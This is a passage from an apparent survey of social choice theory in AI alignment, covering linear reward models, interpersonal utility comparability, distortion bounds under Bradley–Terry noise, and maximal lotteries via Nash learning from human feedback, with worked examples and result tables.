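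Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the comparisons. When an annotator with linear preferences compares two responses, her choice depends only on the direction of the difference between their embeddings, not its length. If the developer rescales every difference to the same length, the comparisons cover all directions evenly, and at least two annotators have different directions of preference, then training satisfies unanimity throughout the embedding space, including for unseen responses. The result holds for any convex, differentiable loss that never decreases, has a lower bound and is rising at zero.

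The proof uses the symmetry of this set-up. For learned weights of a given length, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between them and her own weights, and falls as the angle shrinks. If the learned weights violated unanimity, one could turn them towards every annotator's weights at once. That would reduce every annotator's loss, so the learned weights could not have been the best fit. In the first example, the annotators' weights point along the positive accuracy and warmth axes, while the learned weights point directly opposite the direction midway between those two axes.

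Even coverage is not enough if the lengths vary with direction. Majority consistency can also fail in the ideal case, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt it is desirable there. With two groups of annotators, it would require the reward to jump from one group's preferences to the other's as soon as the majority changed.

A developer can equalise the lengths, but covering the directions evenly is much harder, because an embedding may have hundreds of dimensions while a model's responses to one prompt tend to vary along only a few directions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for neglected directions and either giving those comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. They do not yet have a bound on how many comparisons this would take. What counts as even coverage also depends on the scale of the embedding's axes, as the weights used to counter clones did.

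### When no linear reward can agree with everyone

Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's preferences are linear, which ensures that some linear reward can match all the unanimous judgments. This assumption is doubtful when one function has to score responses to different prompts. Suppose everybody thinks that a joke improves a birthday message but spoils a letter of condolence. If adding the joke changes the embedding by (1, 0) in both cases, any linear reward changes the two scores by the same amount, so it cannot match both judgments.

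Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test for this problem. For each judgment the reward should match, they subtract the embedding of the less preferred response from that of the preferred one. A linear reward can match all the judgments unless some of these differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero. Here the differences are (1, 0) for the birthday message and (−1, 0) for the letter, which add up to zero.

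The differences cannot cancel if there are at most d + 1 responses in d dimensions, the required judgments contain no cycle, and the embeddings have no accidental alignments (such as three points on a line). With 768 dimensions, that allows 769 responses, far fewer than a reward model has to score. When the differences cancel, the unanimous judgments conflict, and the rule from Ge and colleagues cannot return any ranking.

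Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction, or slack, to the linear score of each response. They minimise the total slack needed for the rewards to respect every unanimous judgment and every majority judgment that remains after their procedure removes cycles. A solution always exists, but a new response has no slack, so only the linear part is useful after training. A second version also penalises the linear part for each judgment it fails to respect by a set margin.

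They tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people who disagree. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows how often the linear rewards reversed the groups' judgments in tests with 500 questions and 2,000 statements.

| Embedding | Method | Unanimous judgments reversed | Other majority judgments reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
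| 768 dimensions | Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| 768 dimensions | Linear part of the slack method | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 500 dimensions | Linear Bradley–Terry | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| 500 dimensions | Linear part of the slack method | 5.1% | 16.1% |

With the full embedding, most of the Bradley–Terry model's reversals were avoidable, because other weights on the same embedding produced far fewer. With compressed embeddings, the slack method still reversed fewer judgments overall, but Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous ones in five of the eight settings. One likely reason is that the slack method penalises failing to respect a three-to-two majority as heavily as failing to respect a unanimous judgment. In Bradley–Terry training, the two dissenting votes partly offset the other three, so unanimous judgments have more influence.

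These figures measure how well each method fits the judgments used to train it. Nasipuri and colleagues report no test on new questions, so we cannot tell from them which method generalises better. They also capped Bradley–Terry training at 100 iterations, so some of its reversals may come from an incomplete fit.

### What a more expressive model would cure

A more flexible reward model could handle the joke correctly by letting the joke's effect depend on the type of message. It could also score R′ higher than R without changing the scores of P and Q. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that for two standard kinds of flexibility, no fixed amount is always enough.

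Their first result concerns rewards that are polynomials in the embedding. For any maximum degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses for which training reverses a unanimous judgment, or 4 responses for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. The second result concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. With a suitable limit on the size of the parameters, the construction needs 27 responses for a layer of 2 units and 1,683 for a layer of 10. Both results need only two dimensions and three annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

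A reward model of any fixed size may therefore fail on some set of responses. But if the responses in a given set have distinct embeddings, a large enough model can give each one its own score, and Bradley–Terry training then satisfies unanimity on that set. Larger reward models should therefore reverse fewer of the unanimous judgments in their training data, although these worst-case constructions do not show how often real models reverse them.

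Flexibility does not provide the same guarantee for unseen responses. A model that can give every response its own score can fit the comparisons of P, Q and R perfectly and still give R′ any score, because the score of R′ depends on how the network extrapolates, and those comparisons do not determine that. A linear model extrapolates predictably, though sometimes wrongly.

A more expressive reward model would not satisfy IIA or pairwise majority consistency either, because its ranking approaches the Borda ranking, which violates both, as it becomes able to score each response without constraints from its other scores.

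## Do scores escape the theorems where rankings cannot?

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule receives only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose annotators instead scored every response, and the developer ranked responses by their total scores. Totals can't form a cycle, and the order of two responses depends only on their own scores. Nobody is a dictator, and if everyone scores x higher than y, x has the higher total. But adding different people's scores makes sense only if the scores share a unit.

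### Numbers without a common unit

Utilities are cardinal when the sizes of the differences between them have meaning, and economists usually get that meaning from lotteries. If an annotator is indifferent between getting response a for certain and a fair coin toss between b and c, her utility for a is halfway between her utilities for b and c. Her preferences over lotteries fix her utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all her utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes none of her preferences.

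But it can change the totals. In the table, the three annotators from the running example have utilities that match their rankings (abc, bca and cab).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Annotator 3, multiplied by 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| New total | 9 | 7 | 11 |

The first totals rank the responses b, a, c, and the second rank them c, a, b. Multiplying annotator 3's utilities by 5 reverses the collective ranking, although the original and multiplied utilities represent the same preferences.

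In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for turning everyone's utilities into a collective ranking satisfies Arrow's conditions if rescaling any one person's utilities must leave that ranking unchanged. This requirement expresses the view that utilities are not comparable between people. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) here means that the collective order of two responses depends only on people's utilities for those two.

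The proof shows that such a rule can't use the sizes of the numbers. Suppose annotator 1 scores response a at 4 and response b at 3. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 30 turns these scores into 10 and 0, and a suitable multiplier and constant can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. Rescaling doesn't affect the collective ranking, and by IIA the other responses don't matter, so the order of a and b can depend only on who prefers a and who prefers b. The rule therefore uses only the annotators' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

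A developer could try to create a common unit by setting each person's least favourite response to 0 and favourite to 1. In the example, this gives totals of 1.5 for a, 1.75 for b and 1.25 for c. But suppose annotator 3's original utility for c had been 1.25 instead of 2. Her adjusted utility for a would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and a would overtake b by 1.8 to 1.75, although nobody's original utility for a or b had changed. This method avoids Sen's result by violating IIA.

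With generated text, everyone's best and worst responses also depend on what the model happened to sample. Fixed reference points would remove that dependence, for example if 0 stood for a blank reply and 1 for the best reply the annotator can imagine. But adding up the resulting scores assumes that the difference between those two points matters equally to everyone, which is a claim about comparability.

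### What comparability makes possible

Comparability comes in several kinds, and each permits different rules. For each kind, the table lists what can be compared, which changes to the utilities must leave the collective ranking unchanged, and a rule that satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions.

| What one can compare between people | Changes that must not matter | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
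| Nothing | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Dictatorship only |
| Gains and losses | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Highest total utility |
| Levels of utility | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone | Best outcome for the worst-off person |
| Gains, losses and levels | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Either of the previous two |
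| Who is above or below a meaningful zero | A separate multiplier for each person | Highest product of utilities, if all are positive |

Suppose two annotators have utilities of 0 and 9 for response x and 4 each for response y. The total favours x, by 9 to 8, but y is better for the worst-off person. If we can compare only levels, we may replace every number with its square root. The utilities are then 0 and 3 for x and 2 each for y, so the total favours y, which is still better for the worst-off person. If we can compare only gains, we may instead add 5 to the first annotator's original utilities. The total still favours x, but the rule that puts the worst-off person first now favours x too, because the lowest utility is 5 under x and 4 under y.

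Comparing responses by the product of people's utilities requires a zero point for each person but no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by 5 multiplies every response's product by 5 and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The product also favours even outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but with two people the products are 4 and 3.

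Stronger conditions narrow the choice further. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that when gains in utility can be compared between people but levels cannot, ranking by total utility is the only rule that satisfies IIA, treats people alike, and ranks x above y whenever x is better for someone and worse for nobody.

These results originally assumed that people could have any utilities at all. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2005) proves that most of them also hold for restricted domains, including standard economic preferences over public and private goods. The domains must satisfy a stronger version of the saturation condition used to extend Arrow's theorem to such preferences. On these domains, structure in people's preferences does not make up for the lack of comparability.

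In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Roughly, the indifference condition means that society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. Both society's utility and each person's are averages over a lottery's possible outcomes, so the dependence must be linear.

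Harsanyi's theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time and therefore doesn't need IIA, but it doesn't supply the weights. If we multiply annotator 3's utilities by 5 and divide her weight by 5, the sum stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we choose a unit for each person's utilities. Sen also objected that utilities derived from choices between lotteries may partly measure attitudes to risk, in which case a weighted sum of them may not be a sum of people's welfare.

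In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities when aligning a model. They assume that utilities are linear in an embedding, and the designer chooses the weights. They measure each person's welfare relative to a model that chooses between two responses at random, which sets the zero point of each person's scale. The unit comes from assuming that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A designer can then also limit how much any person or group loses, or maximise the welfare of the worst-off person.

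### Does noise give annotators a common unit?

RLHF derives scores from annotators' choices using the Bradley–Terry model. The model is equivalent to assuming that an annotator comparing two responses adds a random error to her utility for each and picks the one with the higher total. Errors often reverse a small gap in utility but rarely a large one, so an annotator who nearly always picks y over y′ must have a strong preference.

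Suppose annotator i has utilities uᵢ, and her errors have a typical size of sᵢ. She picks y over y′ with probability

σ([uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′)] / sᵢ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Doubling both an annotator's utilities and the size of her errors, sᵢ, leaves the probabilities of her choices unchanged, so we can infer only the ratio of utilities to error size from her choices. Assuming that sᵢ is the same for everyone puts all annotators' utilities in a common unit.

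This assumption can lead to large errors about how strongly people prefer one response to another. If one annotator picks y 95 per cent of the time and another picks y′ 73 per cent of the time, the first appears to have a preference about three times as strong, but she may just read more carefully. Collecting more comparisons would not settle this, because careful people with mild preferences make the same choices as careless people with strong ones.

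Comparisons also reveal only differences in utility, so they provide no zero point shared across people. Even if everyone's errors are the same size, the data can support maximising total utility but not putting the worst-off person first. Standard RLHF fits a single set of scores to everybody's choices rather than estimating each person's utilities, so it treats disagreement between people as noise within one person.

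### The same comparisons can hide different totals

Pooling comparisons loses information even when annotators share a unit of utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose x over y with probability σ(η[u(x) − u(y)]). The constant η is the same for everyone and measures how consistent people's choices are. If someone picks her preferred response 99 per cent of the time when the two responses differ in utility by the maximum of 1, η is ln 99, or about 4.60.

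With this value of η, we can construct two populations with identical comparison results. In the first, 2 per cent of people value response x at 1 and y at 0, and they pick x 99 per cent of the time. The other 98 per cent value x at 0 and y at 0.0087, so they pick x 49 per cent of the time. Response x therefore wins half of all comparisons (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.49 = 0.5), but its average utility is 0.02, while y's is about 0.0085. In the second population, x and y swap places, so the comparisons are still evenly split but y has the higher average utility.

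If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish these populations. Each minority member's preference is about 115 times as strong as each majority member's, but the probability of choosing a favourite can't exceed 100 per cent. The minority's choices are 49 percentage points from an even split and the majority's are 1 point from it, so a person in the minority has only 49 times as much influence. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the gap in utility, because the average choice would then reveal the average gap.

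The problem gets worse with many responses. Suppose one response has x's utilities and 99 others have y's. Every pair is evenly split, so no rule can identify the best response. A random choice has an average utility of about 0.0086, and the best response has about 2.3 times as much.

### How much utility can training lose?

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves. In older work on distortion, people always choose the response they prefer, however small the difference. Gölz and colleagues recount that, under this assumption, the distortion of any rule grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of alternatives, even if the rule may use chance. The Borda rule has infinite distortion. Such bounds would be useless for text, where m is enormous.

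Noisy choices make it possible to limit distortion whatever the number of responses. The main quantity is

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e⁻^η) / (1 − e⁻^η)

which is about η/2 when η is large. If each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D(η) when there are many responses. The proof uses the kind of population just described, with a majority that cares less and less. (A misprint in the appendix gives the minority's probability for both groups.) If annotators make two or more comparisons each, the bound still covers any rule that gives a response which loses every majority contest a probability of at most 1/m.

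Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, achieves this bound. The proof encloses the S-shaped curve σ between straight lines. If U(x) is the average utility of x, the share of people who choose x over y is at most

1/2 + (η/4) U(x) − (σ(η) − 1/2) U(y)

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Substituting the Nash policy for x and the best policy for y gives (η/4) U(Nash) ≥ (σ(η) − 1/2) U(best). Since D(η) = (η/4) / (σ(η) − 1/2), the best policy's utility is at most D(η) times the Nash policy's.

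When standard training puts no limit on how far the policy may move from the base model, the proof uses this step twice, so the upper bound is D(η)². Gölz and colleagues also give a lower bound for this case, which approaches η as η grows. The formulas give the following values.

| η | Chance of picking the preferred response when the gap is largest | Nash learning, and the best any rule can guarantee | Standard training with no limit on movement |
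|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | Between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 2.34 | Between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | Between 8.03 and 25.00 |

Standard training can do much worse when the policy must stay close to the base model. Take η = 10 and a population in which 99.955 per cent of people value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the other 0.045 per cent value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The average utilities of a and b are about 0.1 and 0.00045. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve c. Response a then wins about 0.035 per cent of its comparisons and b about 0.050 per cent, because the majority picks c almost every time, so its mild preference for a over b has little effect on their win rates. Training therefore gives b a higher reward than a.

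This would do no harm if the policy could switch to c. But if the base model hardly ever writes c and the policy can't move far enough from it to start, the choice is between a and b. Training then picks b, which has about 1/220 of a's average utility. In such examples, distortion grows exponentially with η. If the developer does not sample the two responses in each comparison independently, distortion can be arbitrarily large for any value of η. Nash learning's guarantee of D(η) holds in all these cases.

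The example depends on a severe mismatch, since c dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the base model's output. Developers can avoid this mismatch by sampling the comparisons from the base model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, responds to the exponential result by analysing training that clips extreme rewards. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. It reports that standard training produces a model nearly as good on average as the best possible one when the compared responses and the base model's output have the same distribution, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Some loss remains under any rule, because comparisons from a population like the one with the 2 per cent minority don't reveal its best response, however the developer samples them.

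The exponential result is therefore a reason to avoid mismatched data, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF fails badly. All of these bounds describe worst cases, and none estimates the loss in a real population.

They also depend on comparability. Everyone must have the same η and, because distortion is a ratio, zero utility must have a meaning. If we add 1 to every utility in the example with the 2 per cent minority, the averages become 1.02 and 1.0085, and the ratio falls from 2.34 to about 1.01, although nobody's preferences have changed.

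### What richer data would reveal

Asking each annotator more than one question can reveal how strong preferences are. Imagine one population in which everyone is indifferent between x and y, and another in which half strongly prefer x and half strongly prefer y. If we ask each person once, the answers split evenly in both populations. If we ask each person twice and their errors are independent, half of the first population give the same answer both times, compared with 98 per cent of the second (again with η at 4.60). In practice people may remember their first answer, so a developer would have to ask about different but related pairs.

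Halpern and colleagues describe work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues on linear utilities. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how many people have each type of preference, and a designer can then maximise any measure of welfare, including egalitarian ones. The linear structure matters because it connects a person's answers about different pairs. Without it, two answers about the same pair would not distinguish the population with the 2 per cent minority from its mirror image, because in both populations people pick x twice exactly as often as they pick y twice. A third answer would barely distinguish them, since about 13.5 per cent of people would pick x all three times in the first population and 13.0 per cent in the second.

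Halpern and colleagues also report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that asking for the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, identifies utilities almost completely under suitable conditions. Echenique and colleagues use the time an annotator takes to answer, since people tend to decide faster when the difference in utility between the responses is large.

These methods still require assuming a common unit across people. Repeated answers reveal the size of someone's preferences only relative to her own errors, and some people make fewer errors than others. Response times have a similar problem, because some people read faster. Direct ratings would give numbers, but one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, and people may exaggerate.

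### Is comparing people a matter of fact or a value judgment?

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person gains more satisfaction than another, so comparing people's satisfaction is a value judgment. Arrow went further in 1951 and held that such comparisons have no meaning. Harsanyi disagreed, pointing out that people make them all the time, for example when they decide which of two friends would enjoy a gift more. They imagine having the other person's tastes and circumstances, and assume that similar people react in similar ways. Harsanyi regarded this as a factual assumption, although a hard one to test.

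For language models, part of the question is factual. Researchers can measure how consistently annotators choose, how long they take, and what they would give up to get a response they prefer. If an inconsistent annotator also makes many mistakes on questions with known answers, that is evidence that her inconsistency reflects carelessness rather than weak preferences.

Measurements can't determine how much each person's preference should count. Two annotators may feel equally strongly about a response to a medical question, one because she has the illness and the other because he dislikes bullet points. A designer who gives them equal weight makes a value judgment, even if their feelings are measured perfectly. Using the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise for everyone is also a value judgment, because it gives more weight to people who choose consistently. This judgment is easy to miss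 because it looks like a statistical assumption.

Sen proposed partial comparability, a middle option between exact comparisons of people's utilities and none. It allows a range of units for each person and accepts a collective judgment only if it holds throughout the range. If we multiply annotator 3's utilities in the first table by k, the totals are 4 + k for a, 7 for b and 1 + 2k for c. All three responses tie when k is 3, the ranking is b, a, c for any smaller k, and it is c, a, b for any larger one. People who disagree about how much annotator 3's preferences should count can therefore still agree to choose b, as long as they would all multiply her utilities by less than 3.

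## Does choosing responses at random escape the theorems?

Whichever response a developer picks in the running example, two of the three annotators prefer another one. The developer could instead choose at random, giving a, b and c a probability of one third each. This suits language models, which already assign a probability to every response and draw one each time they answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* treats a trained model as a probabilistic social choice function, a rule that takes people's rankings and returns a lottery over responses. It recommends one such rule, the maximal lottery.

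### Maximal lotteries

The margin of x over y is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. To compare two lotteries, we average the margin over random draws of one response from each. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn.

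A maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a game. Two players each secretly choose a response, and the player whose response loses the majority vote gives the other points equal to the margin. With finitely many responses, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each player can choose at random, with probabilities that avoid a loss on average whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is to play it with probability 1.

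In the running example, each response beats the next one in the cycle by a margin of 1/3, so the game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each response with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any strategy.

Now suppose the margins are 0.2 for a over b, 0.4 for b over c and 0.6 for c over a. The lottery must break even against each response:

against a: 0.6 × p(c) = 0.2 × p(b)

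against b: 0.2 × p(a) = 0.4 × p(c)

against c: 0.4 × p(b) = 0.6 × p(a)

The solution is a lottery that picks a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response b gets the highest probability because c beats a heavily and only b beats c.

People with consistent rankings could not produce exactly these margins, because their margins around a cycle of three responses can add up to at most 1. But the lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins. If three annotators rank the responses abc, five rank them bca and four rank them cab, the margins are 2/12, 4/12 and 6/12, which have the same ratios and so give the same lottery. The lottery's probabilities do not measure support. Response a is twice as likely to be chosen as c, even though four of the twelve annotators like c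 best and only three like a best.

### What Brandl and Brandt proved

If people have preferences over lotteries, Arrow's question arises again with lotteries as the alternatives. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, gave a positive answer for lotteries over a finite set. Their rule satisfies three conditions:

- Unanimity holds in a strong form. If somebody prefers lottery p to lottery q and nobody prefers q to p, the group prefers p.
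- IIA holds for sets of responses. The group's preferences between lotteries over a and b, for example, depend only on individuals' preferences between lotteries over a and b.
- Anonymity holds, meaning that the rule treats everyone alike, which is stronger than having no dictator.

They give up transitivity. In the running example, the group still prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. In place of transitivity, they require preferences to be continuous (a small enough change in two lotteries does not undo a strict preference) and convex (if two lotteries are both better than q, so is any mixture of them), along with a technical symmetry condition. Continuity and convexity guarantee a best lottery even when preferences form a cycle.

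People may rank the responses in any order, but that ranking must determine how they compare lotteries. They prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when a response drawn from p is more likely to rank above one drawn from q than below it. Brandl and Brandt prove that, if preferences are varied enough, this way of comparing lotteries gives the largest domain on which the three conditions are compatible, and that only one rule satisfies them there. That rule ranks p above q when p's average margin over q is positive, so the maximal lottery ranks first.

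Under this assumption, preferences cannot depend on how much better or worse a response is. An annotator who ranks a helpful answer first, a refusal second and a dangerous answer third must prefer a 51 per cent chance of help and a 49 per cent chance of danger to a certain refusal. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for such preferences, but the preferences are hard to accept when one outcome is much worse than the others. Even one person's preferences can be cyclic. Suppose she ranks w, x, y and z from best to worst. She prefers x to a lottery with 40 per cent w and 60 per cent y, prefers that lottery to one with 60 per cent w and 40 per cent z, and prefers the last lottery to x.

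If individuals and the group must instead compare lotteries by expected utility, Arrow's impossibility still holds for four or more alternatives, as Kalai and Schmeidler showed in 1977. A rule that treats everyone alike is then possible only if each person sorts the alternatives into just two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and that rule is approval voting.

If people judge lotteries by their expected utility, the maximal lottery can also be worse for everyone than a single fixed response. Suppose we add a response d that each annotator in the running example ranks third, so the rankings are abdc, bcda and cadb. Response d loses to each of the others by two votes to one, so the lottery still chooses a, b and c with probability one third each. If each annotator values their first to fourth choices at 10, 9, 8 and 0, the lottery is worth about 6.3 to each of them, and getting d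 for certain is worth 8.

The rule's version of IIA is also weaker than Arrow's original condition would be if applied to lotteries. Arrow's condition would require the group's order of p and q to depend only on how each person orders p and q. Let p be a 60 per cent chance of a and a 40 per cent chance of c, and let q be b for certain. An annotator with the ranking abc prefers p, and one with the ranking bac prefers q. Together they prefer q, because the second annotator is certain to prefer its outcome, while the first has only a 60 per cent chance of preferring p's. If the second annotator's ranking changes to cba, she still prefers q, but now has only a 60 per cent chance of preferring its outcome. The two preferences then cancel out, and the group is indifferent. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that a stronger IIA, covering every convex set of lotteries, would turn their theorem back into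 an impossibility.

The uniqueness of this rule depends on all of these assumptions about preferences and independence. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls it the only probabilistic rule that circumvents Arrow's theorem, a claim that needs this qualification.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer cannot list every response and solve the game directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a language model to play it.

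They first replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start from a language model prompted to compare responses and train it further on human comparisons. A preference model can represent cycles, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the reason for this line of research. Unlike Borda scores, its estimates also don't depend on which responses the developer sampled, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

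Next, they set up a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. To keep both policies close to the base model, they penalize each policy's payoff by τ times its KL distance from that model. The game with these penalties has exactly one equilibrium.

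Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches this equilibrium in rounds. Let P(y, π′) be the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π′, and let η be the step size. Each round has two steps:

opponent: π′(y) proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) × π_base(y)^(ητ)

new policy: π(y) proportional to π′(y) × exp(η P(y, π′))

The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the base model, and the update makes responses that do well against that blend more likely. Many older algorithms for such games converge only if all the past policies are averaged, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. Nash-MD avoids this because its latest policy converges. For large networks, Munos and colleagues approximate these steps by sampling one response from the policy and one from the opponent, then using the preference model's output as the reward.

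They tested the method on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to a standard RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time, but preferred a version that played only against itself to the same RLHF model 48.9 per cent of the time. They caution that the comparison is not fair because the two methods relied on different learned preference models. The comparison also measures the quality of summaries and does not show whether the policy mixes responses as a maximal lottery would.

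### Does this training produce a maximal lottery?

Without the penalty, Nash learning and the maximal lottery use the same game. If indifferent people choose at random, the share who choose x over y is (1 + margin)/2. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change the best strategy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the equivalence for all responses up to a fixed maximum length.

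Its experiments trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons per experiment. In one population, three of every five people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. Red has the higher Borda score, by seven points to six, but a majority ranked blue first. This is the experiment in which adding green as a third option made RLHF switch from blue to red. Self-play preference optimisation, a close relative of Nash learning, almost always produced blue with or without green. When the preferences formed an equal cycle, it produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF chose green.

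These results show that the algorithm can solve a game with three options and known payoffs. The payoffs came directly from the shares in the data rather than from a trained preference model, and there was no penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs. The equal cycle is also a weak test, because two features of the training already favour equal thirds: a bonus for varied output, and a uniform sample of the three colours that made up one tenth of each batch. A cycle with unequal margins would test whether the algorithm finds the maximal lottery or only produces varied output.

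The independence test was also easy to pass, because green had almost no probability before it was removed. In the cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, removing c leaves only a and b, and a beats b, so a's probability rises from 1/3 to 1 and b's falls from 1/2 to 0. A maximal lottery is certain to remain maximal after a response is removed only if it gave that response zero probability.

The penalty changes the result further. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the solution with the penalty a quantal response equilibrium, to distinguish it from the Nash equilibrium of the original game. It satisfies

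π(y) proportional to π_base(y) × exp(P(y, π)/τ)

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, and the base model writes a 10 per cent of the time and b 90 per cent. The maximal lottery always picks a. With the penalty, training multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(0.1/τ). The model then writes a about 23 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1, 45 per cent when τ is 0.05, and more than 99.9 per cent when τ is 0.01. Even if everyone preferred a, the model would still write b about 6 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1.

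A smaller τ brings the policy closer to the maximal lottery but weakens the guarantee of convergence. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds when τ is 0.1 and about 800,000 when τ is 0.01. The proof assumes that the developer can set each response's probability separately.

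### Copies and unlimited responses

Adding exact copies of a response does not change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives the other responses. In the running example, sampling b more often moved a into first place under the Borda rule. In a maximal lottery, the copies of b split its one-third probability, and a and c keep one third each. The same is true if the copies differ slightly in quality, as long as every annotator ranks them next to one another, because each copy then has the same margins against a and c.

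The protection fails if a copy changes even a few comparisons with other responses. Suppose 1,000 annotators split evenly between a and b, so that an even lottery is maximal (as is any other mixture of the two). The model then writes b′, which is b with a comma corrected. Most annotators find b′ slightly better than b, and one annotator who preferred a to b prefers b′ to a. b′ therefore beats both a and b, and a's probability falls to zero. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are to the original. If a model writes a hundred versions of one side's answer to a closely divided question and two of the other's, the first side has many more chances of including a version that wins.

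An infinite set of responses may have no maximal lottery. Suppose there is no length limit and everyone prefers the longer of any two responses. For any lottery, there is some length L that its responses exceed less than 1 per cent of the time, so a response one word longer than L beats it at least 99 per cent of the time. A length limit would again solve the problem.

The penalty can also restore a solution without a length limit. Unlike a reward equal to length, the probability that people prefer a response can't exceed 1. The factor exp(P(y, π)/τ) therefore lies between 1 and exp(1/τ), the weights have a finite sum, and a standard fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium exists. That equilibrium depends on how often the base model writes long responses, not only on people's preferences.

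### Different answers by chance

On a question with two sides, a maximal lottery usually involves no chance. If 55 per cent of people prefer an answer in favour of closing the city centre to cars and 45 per cent prefer one against, it always gives the answer in favour. Copying the favourite of a randomly chosen person would instead give the minority's answer 45 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied and the penalty is negligible, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three. A cycle among some of the responses doesn't guarantee mixing. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote and receives all the probability.

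Liu and colleagues nevertheless present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because under their model of rankings a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. As with cycles, this holds only when the number of annotators is fixed. With enough annotators, the response with the highest weight is almost certainly the Condorcet winner, and mixing no longer preserves minority preferences.

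Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. This is true when majority preferences form a cycle. If 34, 33 and 33 per cent of people hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 34, 32 and 34 per cent, whereas reward training without a penalty always picks a. But with only two responses, the lottery switches completely from one to the other as support crosses 50 per cent.

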